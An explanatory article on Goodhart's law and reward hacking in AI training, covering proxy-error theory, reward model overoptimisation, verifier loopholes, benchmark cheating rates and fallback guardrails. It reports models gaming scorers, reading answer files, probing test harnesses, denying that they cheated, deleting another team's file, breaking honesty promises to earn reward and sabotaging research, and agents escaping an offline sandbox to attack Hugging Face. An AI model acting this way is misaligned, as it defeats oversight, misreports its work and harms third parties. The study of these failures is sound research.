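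In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The company whose staff had never sent a stock reply was exposed to this problem. Sometimes the designers fitted too simple a formula, and the terms they dropped were negligible only in the range they had observed. In other cases, the relationship itself changes past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolating and extremal Goodhart to extrapolating, and warns that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

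Causal Goodhart comes from intervening on the measure. For example, a teacher who alters the grades in the register raises the measure without changing what the pupils know. Adversarial Goodhart arises when somebody else has an interest in the measure. The standard example, which may be apocryphal, is a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. Training an agent on a proxy reward is like offering the bounty, except that the agent may have had no goal of its own before training.

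These categories describe how errors arise, but how much damage selection does depends on the distribution of the errors, especially on how often very large ones occur.

### Normal errors only disappoint

Take the simplest regressional case. The true value and the error both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and they are independent. Among options with proxy score v, the average true value is

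E[true | proxy = v] = v · σ²_true / (σ²_true + σ²_error)

where the σ² terms are the variances. If the variances are equal, an option with a score of 3 is really worth 1.5 on average, and one with a score of 6 is worth 3. Anyone who took the scores at face value would be disappointed. But a higher score still means a better option, however hard one selects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, draw the consequence: if this were the only effect at work, the true reward could never fall as the proxy rises.

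*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal but keeps the two jointly normal. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the average true value still grows without limit as the threshold on the proxy rises. This is because the factor in front of v becomes Cov(true, proxy) / Var(proxy), which is positive whenever the proxy and the goal are positively correlated. Such a proxy can therefore start to hurt only when the goal and the error are not jointly normal.

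Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that the correlation among the selected options shrinks towards zero even while the goal improves, an outcome they call benign. A lack of correlation among the highest-scoring options is therefore weak evidence of harm, since those options may be too alike to distinguish using the proxy.

### Heavy tails can erase the gain

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Suppose the true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³. A true value above 10 occurs about once in 10²³ options, while an error above 10 occurs once in a thousand. Nearly every option that scores above 10 therefore has an ordinary true value and a huge error. Raising the threshold from 10 to 100 selects options with larger errors but almost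 no higher true value.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected options returns to the average over all options as the threshold rises. Any gain from moderate selection then disappears. They call this catastrophic, although the result is no worse than choosing at random. If the error instead has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without bound.

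The correlation between a proxy and the goal tells us very little, on its own, about how strongly we can select on the proxy before it stops helping. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives rough limits for different kinds of error. Suppose the correlation is 0.99 over all options. With normal errors, the paper's approximation implies that the correlation among the selected options stays clearly positive until we select only the top one in about 50 billion. With thick-tailed errors, selecting anything narrower than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. If the overall correlation is 0.9, the limit with thick-tailed errors is about the top half.

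The heavy-tail problem also affects a common safeguard in the training of language models. Developers penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy, and measure the distance by KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's scores have a heavy tail under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time but very occasionally produces an outcome with an enormous proxy score.

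With the 1/x³ tail, for instance, we could raise the average score by at least 10 by giving scores above 1,000 a total probability of 1 in 100, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Giving scores above a million a total probability of 1 in 100,000 would also raise the average by at least 10, at a divergence of only 0.0003. We can therefore get the same increase with a smaller penalty by relying on rarer, higher scores. If true value has a light tail, such a policy is hardly better than the reference, because it so rarely behaves differently. Kwa and colleagues add that this is only one family of high-scoring policies, and that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would probably move further from the reference and might increase true value in the process.

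### When errors depend on the goal

In all the heavy-tail results so far, the selector loses only what it had gained. It can end up worse off than when it started if large errors tend to occur in bad options.

Even light-tailed errors can then spoil selection. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the true value is normal with variance 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all others have none. The error is zero on average at every true value, yet the highest scores all come from mediocre options, because only those have errors at all. However strict the selection, the average true value can't get beyond 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, since the better of the mediocre options need a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold.)

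Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the true value falls to its minimum. The true value is never negative and averages 1, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the true value is smallest. As the threshold m rises, the average true value shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. A lighter tail makes the decline faster here, the reverse of what one would expect from the independent case. How the error depends on the true value can matter as much as how large the error gets.

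El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the loss can even be infinite. In their construction, the proxy's error has a mean of zero and the same small variance at every value of the goal, so it looks harmless on any ordinary check. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies, and the tail is thickest where the goal is extremely negative. Stricter selection on the proxy then favours ever worse options, without limit.

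These examples are constructed, so they don't show what usually happens. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that we should expect something similar from very capable agents. They consider proxies that score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. In their model, nearly all possible outcomes are far worse for the designer than the present, but an agent that knows little about its environment can't reach most of them. They compare an untrained humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent one that rearranges the world to maximise an arbitrary reward.

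Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, an agent able to find the best policy for its proxy will produce a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an impractically large number of bits of information about the true reward. True reward is bounded in their model, so "catastrophe" means that it falls below a threshold set lower than what an uninformed policy would achieve. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids this and also yields valuable results, so true reward shows the familiar rise and fall, here as capability increases. The result depends heavily on the premise that good outcomes are very rare among those the agent can reach, which is plausible for an agent that could remake the world but much less so for one that can only answer support tickets.

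### Which mechanism is at work?

The explanations differ in what they predict for a proxy that correlates with the goal at the start:

| Source of the gap | What more optimisation does to the true objective |
|---|---|
| Independent normal errors | Keeps raising it, by less than the scores suggest |
| Independent heavy-tailed errors | Raises it at first, then returns it to the starting average |
| Boundaries of the policy space | May lower it after a bend, at most to the level of the worst policy |
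| Omitted attributes that share resources | Lowers it once the trade stops paying, without limit if an omitted attribute has no floor |
| Errors whose tails depend on the goal | Can lower it to its minimum, or without limit |

These predictions let us rule out some explanations. When Gao and colleagues optimised language models against reward models, the score from a larger model standing in for human judges first rose and then fell. They note that independent normal errors cannot produce that curve.

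Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of an openly available reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. Its scores for 16,000 replies sampled from the language model Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences that the reward model would score unusually highly, but found only modest gains, from text that Llama would almost never produce. Scores for 30,000 random token sequences were harder to interpret. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it could have missed heavy tails, and the reward model was small by present standards.

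If the tails really are light, the true reward would have kept rising with any kind of independent error. Kwa and colleagues therefore think the most likely explanation for the decline is that errors and quality are linked. A policy that seeks out high errors may activate features in the reward model that people actively dislike. They don't explain why this would happen, and they acknowledge that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails than the ones they could test.

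## How often does it happen, and how large is the loss?

Karwowski and colleagues estimated how often proxies fail by generating small decision problems at random and recording the true return in each as they increased the optimisation pressure. Examples built to show a proxy failing would be a poor guide to this frequency.

### Random rewards in small worlds

The problems were set in four kinds of world. The gridworlds are square grids, two to fourteen cells a side, where the agent moves until it reaches one of two corners. The cliff worlds are similar, except that any move beside the cliff has a 50% chance of sending the agent over the edge. The third kind has up to 512 states and random probabilities of moving between them. The fourth is a tree in which half of the final branches end the task and the other half lead back to the root.

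In each world, Karwowski and colleagues drew two reward functions at random. The first, R₀, served as the true reward, and they made the proxies by blending it with the second:

R_t = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁

The proxy is the true reward when t is 0 and the other reward when t is 1. Each run used ten proxies. In a world with many states, two random rewards are nearly perpendicular, so the blends range from almost perfect proxies to ones with hardly any information about the goal.

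To measure the loss, they rescaled returns so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The drop is the highest true return at any optimisation pressure minus the true return at full pressure. The help desk's scores need no rescaling, because always waiting already scores 0 a minute and always resolving tickets scores 1. Its value to customers peaked at 0.44 and ended at 0.20, so its drop would be 0.24, more than half of the peak value.

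More optimisation of the proxy lowered the true return in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points. It never did so in the rest, although the final policy could still be mediocre.

This figure depends heavily on what went into the sample. It counts every drop, however small. It would have been lower if more of the blends had been close to the true reward, since optimizing a proxy at a small angle to the true reward is less likely to cause a drop. The drops were also less severe for agents with low discount factors, which give most of the weight to immediate rewards. The experiment computed each policy exactly, whereas a neural network might fail to find the best way to exploit a proxy.

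The larger difficulty is that designers make proxies by leaving out whatever is hard to measure, not by adding random noise to the true reward. Random noise spreads the errors over all the states, while an omission may put them all in one place, where an agent can go and stay. The 19.3 percent shows that Goodharting can happen without a specially contrived example, but it is not the probability that a given company's reward will fail.

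### Proxies that people wrote

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied proxies that a designer might plausibly choose. They trained agents in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and on the Atari game Riverraid. The example of automated cars that learned to block the highway on-ramps comes from this line of work.

They sorted the proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right things in the wrong proportions, such as a pandemic reward that counts both health and the economy but gives one of them far too little weight. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time to represent good traffic. In an error of scope, the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a period. At the help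 desk, counting closed tickets instead of solved problems is an ontological error, while counting solved problems only for customers who write in English would be an error of scope.

Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable by using larger networks, training for longer, giving the agents finer control over their actions, and letting them observe the world more accurately. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy return and a lower true return than weaker ones. In some cases, the true return held up as capability increased and then fell sharply at a certain point, because the agent had switched to a different kind of behaviour, such as blocking cars from merging instead of letting them in.

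Karwowski and colleagues note in their summary of the study that most of these hand-built proxies led to reward hacking. That share is much higher than 19.3 percent, but Pan and colleagues were looking for proxies that go wrong, so it isn't an estimate for proxies in general either. The sudden shifts are the more useful result, because a company that tests a proxy on a small agent, finds no harm and then trains a larger one may get no warning.

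One possible response is to have an algorithm search for the reward that produces the best results, instead of writing proxies by hand. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tests this in small worlds where agents have artificial needs and earn reward for reducing them. In earlier work by the same group, agents with a hand-designed reward could take an easy action that reset their needs. They learned to keep taking it and stopped solving their task, even though solving the task would have earned them more of the proxy reward.

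For the new experiment, the search adjusted twelve numbers that define the needs and selected the reward that produced the best task performance. The researchers then added a free reset action, which had not been available during the search, and trained the agent again. The agent's learning collapsed, and it performed worse than an agent trained on the task reward alone. A search can reject a reward only for loopholes that come up during the search, so a reward that performs well in one environment may have been selected just because that environment lacked the loophole.

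### Reward models and the two curves

For language models, the proxy is often a reward model. Measuring how much damage optimising one does requires knowing the true reward, and asking people to judge every reply at every stage of training is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. This "gold" model labelled pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and check the gold score at any point, at little cost.

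They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so the model itself never changes. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as

d = √KL

where KL is the KL divergence from the initial policy. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Best-of-n moves the policy slowly on this scale. Its KL divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives d ≈ 1.9 for the best of 100 replies and d ≈ 2.9 for the best of 10,000.

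If the gold score starts at zero, simple formulas fit both cases closely. Each formula has two constants, α and β, whose values differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that gain. The lower rows of the table follow from the formulas by calculus.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
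| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

The gain disappears at twice the distance of its peak with best-of-n, and at e times the distance of its peak (about 2.7 times) with reinforcement learning. In KL divergence, which is the distance squared, the factors are 4 and about 7.4. The gain therefore falls more gradually after the peak with reinforcement learning, relative to where the peak is. But the same distance doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under the two methods, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further to achieve a comparable improvement.

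The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, which made the curves useful for prediction. In Karwowski and colleagues' summary, the decline was less pronounced when the reward model was larger or was trained on more data. The decline also began later with these better proxies.

The curves are fitted to experimental results, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be exact near the start, where its slope becomes infinite. The experiments also used another reward model, the gold model, to stand in for the true goal. Satisfying a preference that the gold model shared with the proxies, but not with people, therefore counted as a real improvement. A one-point drop in gold score also has no fixed meaning for a user. The results are therefore better evidence of where the turning point is than of how large the loss is.

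At the time, this was the clearest evidence that overoptimisation of a language model follows a regular pattern. But the models were small by 2026 standards, and reward models are no longer the only important source of reward. For mathematics and programming, developers now often use a verifier, an automatic check that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests.

### When the verifier accepts a wrong answer

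A verifier can look like the true objective itself, since an answer is either right or wrong. Yet code can pass every test available and still fail on inputs that the tests leave out. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what happens when training rewards such mistakes. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones, called hacks. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of hacks among those. The average reward is p, and the share of responses that are correct is p(1 − q). For example, if the verifier at first accepts 60 percent of responses and a fifth of those are hacks, 48 percent of all responses are correct. If acceptance later rises to 90 percent but half of the accepted responses are hacks, the average reward has risen by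 half, while the share of correct responses has fallen to 45 percent.

In general, correctness falls at the moments when

p · (dq/dt) > (1 − q) · (dp/dt)

The left side is the correctness lost because accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained because the model gets more responses accepted.

Two effects determine whether the share of hacks grows. First, training reinforces hacks in proportion to their share of accepted responses, other things being equal. Second, learning to prefer correct answers can also affect hacks, depending on what features the responses share. Suppose correct answers usually sound more confident than rejected ones, and hacks sound more confident still. As the model learns to prefer correct answers, it also starts to sound more confident, which favours hacks. Moya and colleagues call this correctness-to-hack leakage. It can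 also make hacks less likely.

Because of the first effect, whether an imperfect verifier does harm depends on the policy that training starts from. In simple one-step decision problems, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of hacks among accepted responses. When it was 10 percent, correctness and reward improved together. At 30 percent, correctness first improved and then declined, and at 50 percent it declined throughout.

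In another experiment, a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so a model that copied the hint would pass without doing the task. After twenty rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

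This is about as large as a gap between proxy and goal can get, but the experiment made such a gap easy to produce. The prompt supplied the wrong answer that would pass, and before reinforcement learning began, the researchers had trained the model on examples of which 30 percent were hacks. The result shows how bad things can get when a verifier has a large loophole, but it doesn't measure how often developers use such verifiers.

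There is evidence that models find hacks that nobody put into the prompt. Moya and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Helff and colleagues in which models had to work out a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with verifiable rewards often skipped the rule and listed each example's label instead. The verifier accepted this because it checked only whether the response labelled those examples correctly.

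Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect such failures from the training record alone, even if the record includes every prompt, response, reward and update. If the verifier's decisions stay the same, the record is the same whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong. A second measure is useful here only if it carries some information about correctness that the verifier lacks.

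Audits are one source of that information. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked whether accepted responses were truly correct, then adjusted each training update to make the hacks they found less likely while trying not to slow the growth in reward. Correctness reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted response and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them. Their formal guarantee, however, assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy might produce and that the correction is strong enough to overcome the reward's incentive to hack.

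### Cheating by released models

Outside researchers seldom see the rewards that AI companies use in training, so most current figures come from giving a finished model a task with a loophole and counting how often it cheats.

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests 20 models for reward hacking. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table shows selected results.

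| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Differences between neighbouring models in this ranking mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which spans almost the whole distance between the scores of GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. But the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, so at least some developers are producing models that do better on this test.

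Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This is the pattern of the omitted attribute, because the measure counted free space but not the other team's need for the file.

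Other tests better show how much cheating inflates a score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises, each with three different prompts, and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. For some models, the pass rate was as much as five times the rate without cheating. The models cheated by looking up published solutions on the internet, reading answers from the test's files, and probing the system running the exercise.

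Earlier audits of Cybench, a widely used cybersecurity benchmark, had found much less cheating. One found it in 0.3 percent of the logs, and another in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. The models or their access to the internet may have differed, and some audits may have missed cases. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes whose use a program can detect. This makes the count more trustworthy, but it measures what agents do when a loophole is present, not how often ordinary tasks contain one.

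How often models cheat also depends on their instructions. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, listed forbidden actions, and warned of the consequences, the share of attempts with cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Under the strictest prompt, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and for four models an added instruction made cheating more frequent.

How often a model cheats can also depend on how hard the task is. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with several steps, where an agent could skip a check or alter the code that evaluates it. Some models almost never cheated on the standard tasks but did so more often on harder versions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a low rate of cheating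 on easy tasks is a poor predictor of the rate on hard ones. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative cut of 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The models completed as many tasks as before.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks in 2026 cheated. It also reports that most would not admit it when asked, so asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking.

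In most tests, the only loss is a misleading score, but sometimes the harm is greater. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

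There are reports of reward hacking in everyday use, but no measured rates. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model sorted them and labelled 217, or 6 percent, as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the incidents, and people are more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a dull one. It is also unknown how many tasks the agents completed without complaint, so the 6 percent of complaints can't be converted into a share of all tasks.

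### What a cheating rate reveals about training

A model's cheating rate on evaluations is connected to flaws in its training reward, but it isn't necessarily a measure of how bad that reward was. NIST, the US standards agency, introduces the subject of cheating on evaluations with reward hacking in training, and a model that has often earned reward through loopholes there may well look for them again in a test.

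But the scorer in a test differs from the reward that trained the model. A high cheating rate shows that training failed to remove the behaviour, which could have come from something other than the reward. The model may have picked up shortcuts from human writing, or may not have understood that a shortcut was forbidden. Some of the cheating that Kouremetis found was probably due to such misunderstanding, since explicit instructions prevented so much of it.

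A low rate of cheating is just as hard to interpret. The training reward may never have favoured cheating, or it may have done so and the developer then suppressed the habit with further training. The model may also behave well because it detects the test and predicts that the examiner will reward honesty. All of these models could score 0.8 percent, but they might behave very differently when nobody is checking.

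To find out what a reward did to a model, researchers have to compare versions of the model from different points in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, did this with OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions saved during a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, their term for how far the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores its work.

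Ordinary tests cannot distinguish a model that tries to please the grader from one that tries to do the job, because both act the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same version of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy read that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer the opposite, while the other read the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it read that the grader prefers, its belief about the grader must have caused the difference.

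The documents need to describe the wishes of two parties. In early trials they described only one party's wishes, and the model often inferred that everybody else wanted the same. A shift towards the grader's taste could then have been an attempt to please the user. Before studying o3, the researchers checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version served.

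Across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly favored the grader over other parties as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

The most striking result came from a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
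|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap widened from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise at about the higher rate before it read any of the documents. Believing that the grader wanted the task completed therefore changed little, while believing that the grader wanted honesty made it break the promise much less often. It could evidently keep its promise, but whether it did depended on what it thought would earn reward.

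This is evidence about one training run and a narrow set of tasks. The researchers had planted the beliefs, and something in the documents other than the grader's wishes may have influenced the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this failure doesn't refute the result for o3, but it counts against the idea that any training with verifiable rewards produces a reward-seeker.

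A model that seeks reward does good work when its grader is accurate, so reward-seeking isn't a loss in itself. The danger is that the model will follow an inaccurate grader just as closely, and that nothing constrains its behaviour when there is no grader.

### Harm beyond the task

The losses so far have been on the task itself (slower traffic, worse replies, wrong digits). A language model that learns to cheat on one task may also behave worse on unrelated tasks.

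In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat, either through invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, selecting tasks that it could cheat on. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

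The model also began to do things it had never been rewarded for. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on the software for their own study, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

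The setting was more realistic than most because the tasks came from actual training. But the researchers had taught the model about the hacks in advance and chosen tasks where those hacks worked, so the experiment shows what can follow from reward hacking but not how often it does. Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in gpt-oss-120b. In a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the original model. Learning to cheat seems to have made the model attend more to the grader in general.

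How the developer describes the cheating also affects whether wider misbehaviour follows. When the Anthropic researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but did not begin to misbehave in other ways. Højmark and colleagues consider this technique, called inoculation prompting, only a partial remedy, because later work found that it can still produce undesirable behaviour in new situations.

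## How does a safety condition with a fallback policy work?

A guardrail with a fallback policy can intervene while the agent is working, because a program checks the safety condition before each action. Mao and colleagues studied a load balancer in which the agent distributes incoming requests, such as web searches, among servers that hold copies of the same data.

### Watching the longest queue

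For each request, the agent chooses a server and a timeout. If no answer arrives before the timeout, the load balancer sends a copy of the request to another server and uses whichever answer comes first. Engineers call this hedging. It shortens waits when one server is slow and the others have spare capacity. But each copy adds work, so a timeout that suits light traffic can overload the servers in heavy traffic and make delays grow without limit.

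At each step i, the agent receives the reward

rᵢ = −(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) · Mᵢ

where tᵢ is the time of the step and Mᵢ is the number of unfinished requests. Each unfinished request costs the agent one unit of reward per unit of time, so the costs add up to the total time that requests spend in the system.

The system is stable only if, in the long run, requests arrive more slowly than the servers can process them. The load balancer can't observe this directly, so Mao and colleagues monitor the longest queue instead. If arrivals exceed capacity, some queue must eventually pass any limit, so the measure catches every lasting overload. It also gives false alarms when a chance burst of requests fills a queue even though capacity is sufficient. A false alarm does little harm here, because the fallback policy only makes some requests wait longer than they would under a well-trained agent.

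When any queue reaches the limit of 100 requests, the fallback policy takes over. It sends each new request to the server with the shortest queue, makes no copies, and stays in control until all the queues are empty. A fallback policy doesn't have to perform well, but it must be able to bring the system back to safety from any state in which it takes over. This one can do that as long as the total load is below the total capacity.

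Waiting for the queues to empty also prevents rapid switching. If the agent regained control at 99 requests, it could immediately push the queue over the limit again. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, which applies the same idea to traffic recorded at a large web company, also leaves a gap between the two thresholds. Its fallback policy takes over at 50 requests and hands back control once every queue is below 3.

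Mao and colleagues expect the method to suit systems that behave like queues, where the effects of a bad action fade and a sensible rule can bring the system back to normal. In such systems, designers could also base the safety condition on throughput or delay, or on how the agent performs compared with a fixed rule. For example, a video company might let the agent serve some viewers and a fixed rule serve others, and treat the situation as unsafe when the agent does much worse than the rule.

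### Why using the fallback has to cost something

The guardrail also changes what the agent is trained to do. With Fᵢ equal to 1 while the fallback policy is in control and 0 otherwise, the agent now has to minimise

Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) · Mᵢ + β · Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) · Fᵢ

The first sum is the original objective, and the second penalizes time spent under the fallback policy. Mao and colleagues set β to 500, so one second under the fallback policy counts as much as an extra 500 requests waiting for one second.

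Without the penalty, the agent would learn to trigger the fallback policy on purpose. An untrained agent acts at random, which is much worse than the fallback policy of sending requests to the shortest queue. The easiest way to improve its reward is therefore to fill a queue quickly and let the fallback policy take over. The agent can then get stuck, because a slightly better policy of its own would still do worse than the fallback policy. It might never get good enough to benefit from keeping control.

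The same thing could happen at the help desk. Suppose the fallback policy resolves every ticket properly, which closes 1.0 tickets a minute. An untrained agent that chooses among its three actions at random closes only 0.83, so it gains 0.17 a minute whenever it can make the fallback policy take over. A penalty larger than this gain removes the incentive to do so.

Once the agent has learned to avoid the fallback policy, the penalty is zero and the agent optimizes only the original objective. If that objective is wrong, the penalty has the side effect of training the agent to keep the watched measure below its limit by any available means, including ones that break the measure's correlation with the true objective.

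### What happened when the workload changed

Mao and colleagues tested the guardrail on ten simulated servers of different speeds. Most requests were small and a few were very large. While the agent was learning, they changed the setup without warning, first making small requests more common, then doubling the rate at which requests arrived, and finally shuffling the servers' speeds.

After each change, the agent's old policy soon drove a queue past 100 and the fallback policy took over. If the agent violated the condition repeatedly after a long period without the fallback policy, the training program made the agent's choices more random so that it would explore, then gradually reduced the randomness as the agent found a new policy. The longest queue stayed below 300 requests throughout, and response times stayed below the target of 100 milliseconds. A queue could evidently grow well past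 the limit before the fallback policy brought it down, so designers need to set the limit far below the level that does real damage.

The agent learned better policies than the fixed rules it was compared with, cutting both the average response time and the time within which 90 percent of requests finished. Relative to the best fixed rule, the cut was 9.8 percent under the first workload and 11.5 percent under the third, when requests arrived twice as often. The fallback policy did badly on the slowest requests because it never hedged, so even a weak fallback policy was enough to protect the agent while it learned a much better one.

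An agent without the guardrail failed within the first 1 percent of the run. It sent too many copies of requests and chose servers poorly, so the queues grew without bound. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* explains why an agent may never recover. Once every request takes longer than the longest available timeout, the load balancer copies every request, and the queues can drain only if it stops hedging altogether. While the agent is trying to discover this, the queues keep growing, and it keeps meeting new situations without spending long enough in any of them to learn what to do.

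The reward in this study was close to the true objective. The agent's failures came from exploration and from changes in the workload. The results are good evidence that a fallback policy can contain such failures in a simulated queueing system, but they don't show whether it would also help when the reward is wrong.

### When forbidding states changes nothing

Mao and colleagues also analyse an idealised guardrail, which modifies an MDP so that entering a forbidden state gives a reward of minus infinity and the agent can never leave. They prove that if the optimal policy for the original MDP never enters a forbidden state, it is also optimal for the modified MDP.

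The proof goes as follows:

1. Call a state doomed if it is forbidden, or if every action available there has some chance of leading to a doomed state. Doomed states have a value of minus infinity in the modified problem, because even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite gain.
2. A policy that never enters a forbidden state meets the same situations and collects the same rewards in both problems, so its value in the other states doesn't change.
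3. The modification can make other policies worse, but it can't make any of them better. The policy that was best before is therefore still best.

The experiment only approximates these conditions. Its penalty is finite, and its fallback policy returns control to the agent. Requests also arrive at random, so enough could always come at once to fill a queue, whatever the agent did. Strictly speaking, every state of the load balancer is therefore doomed, so the theorem is useful only if we ignore very unlikely events.

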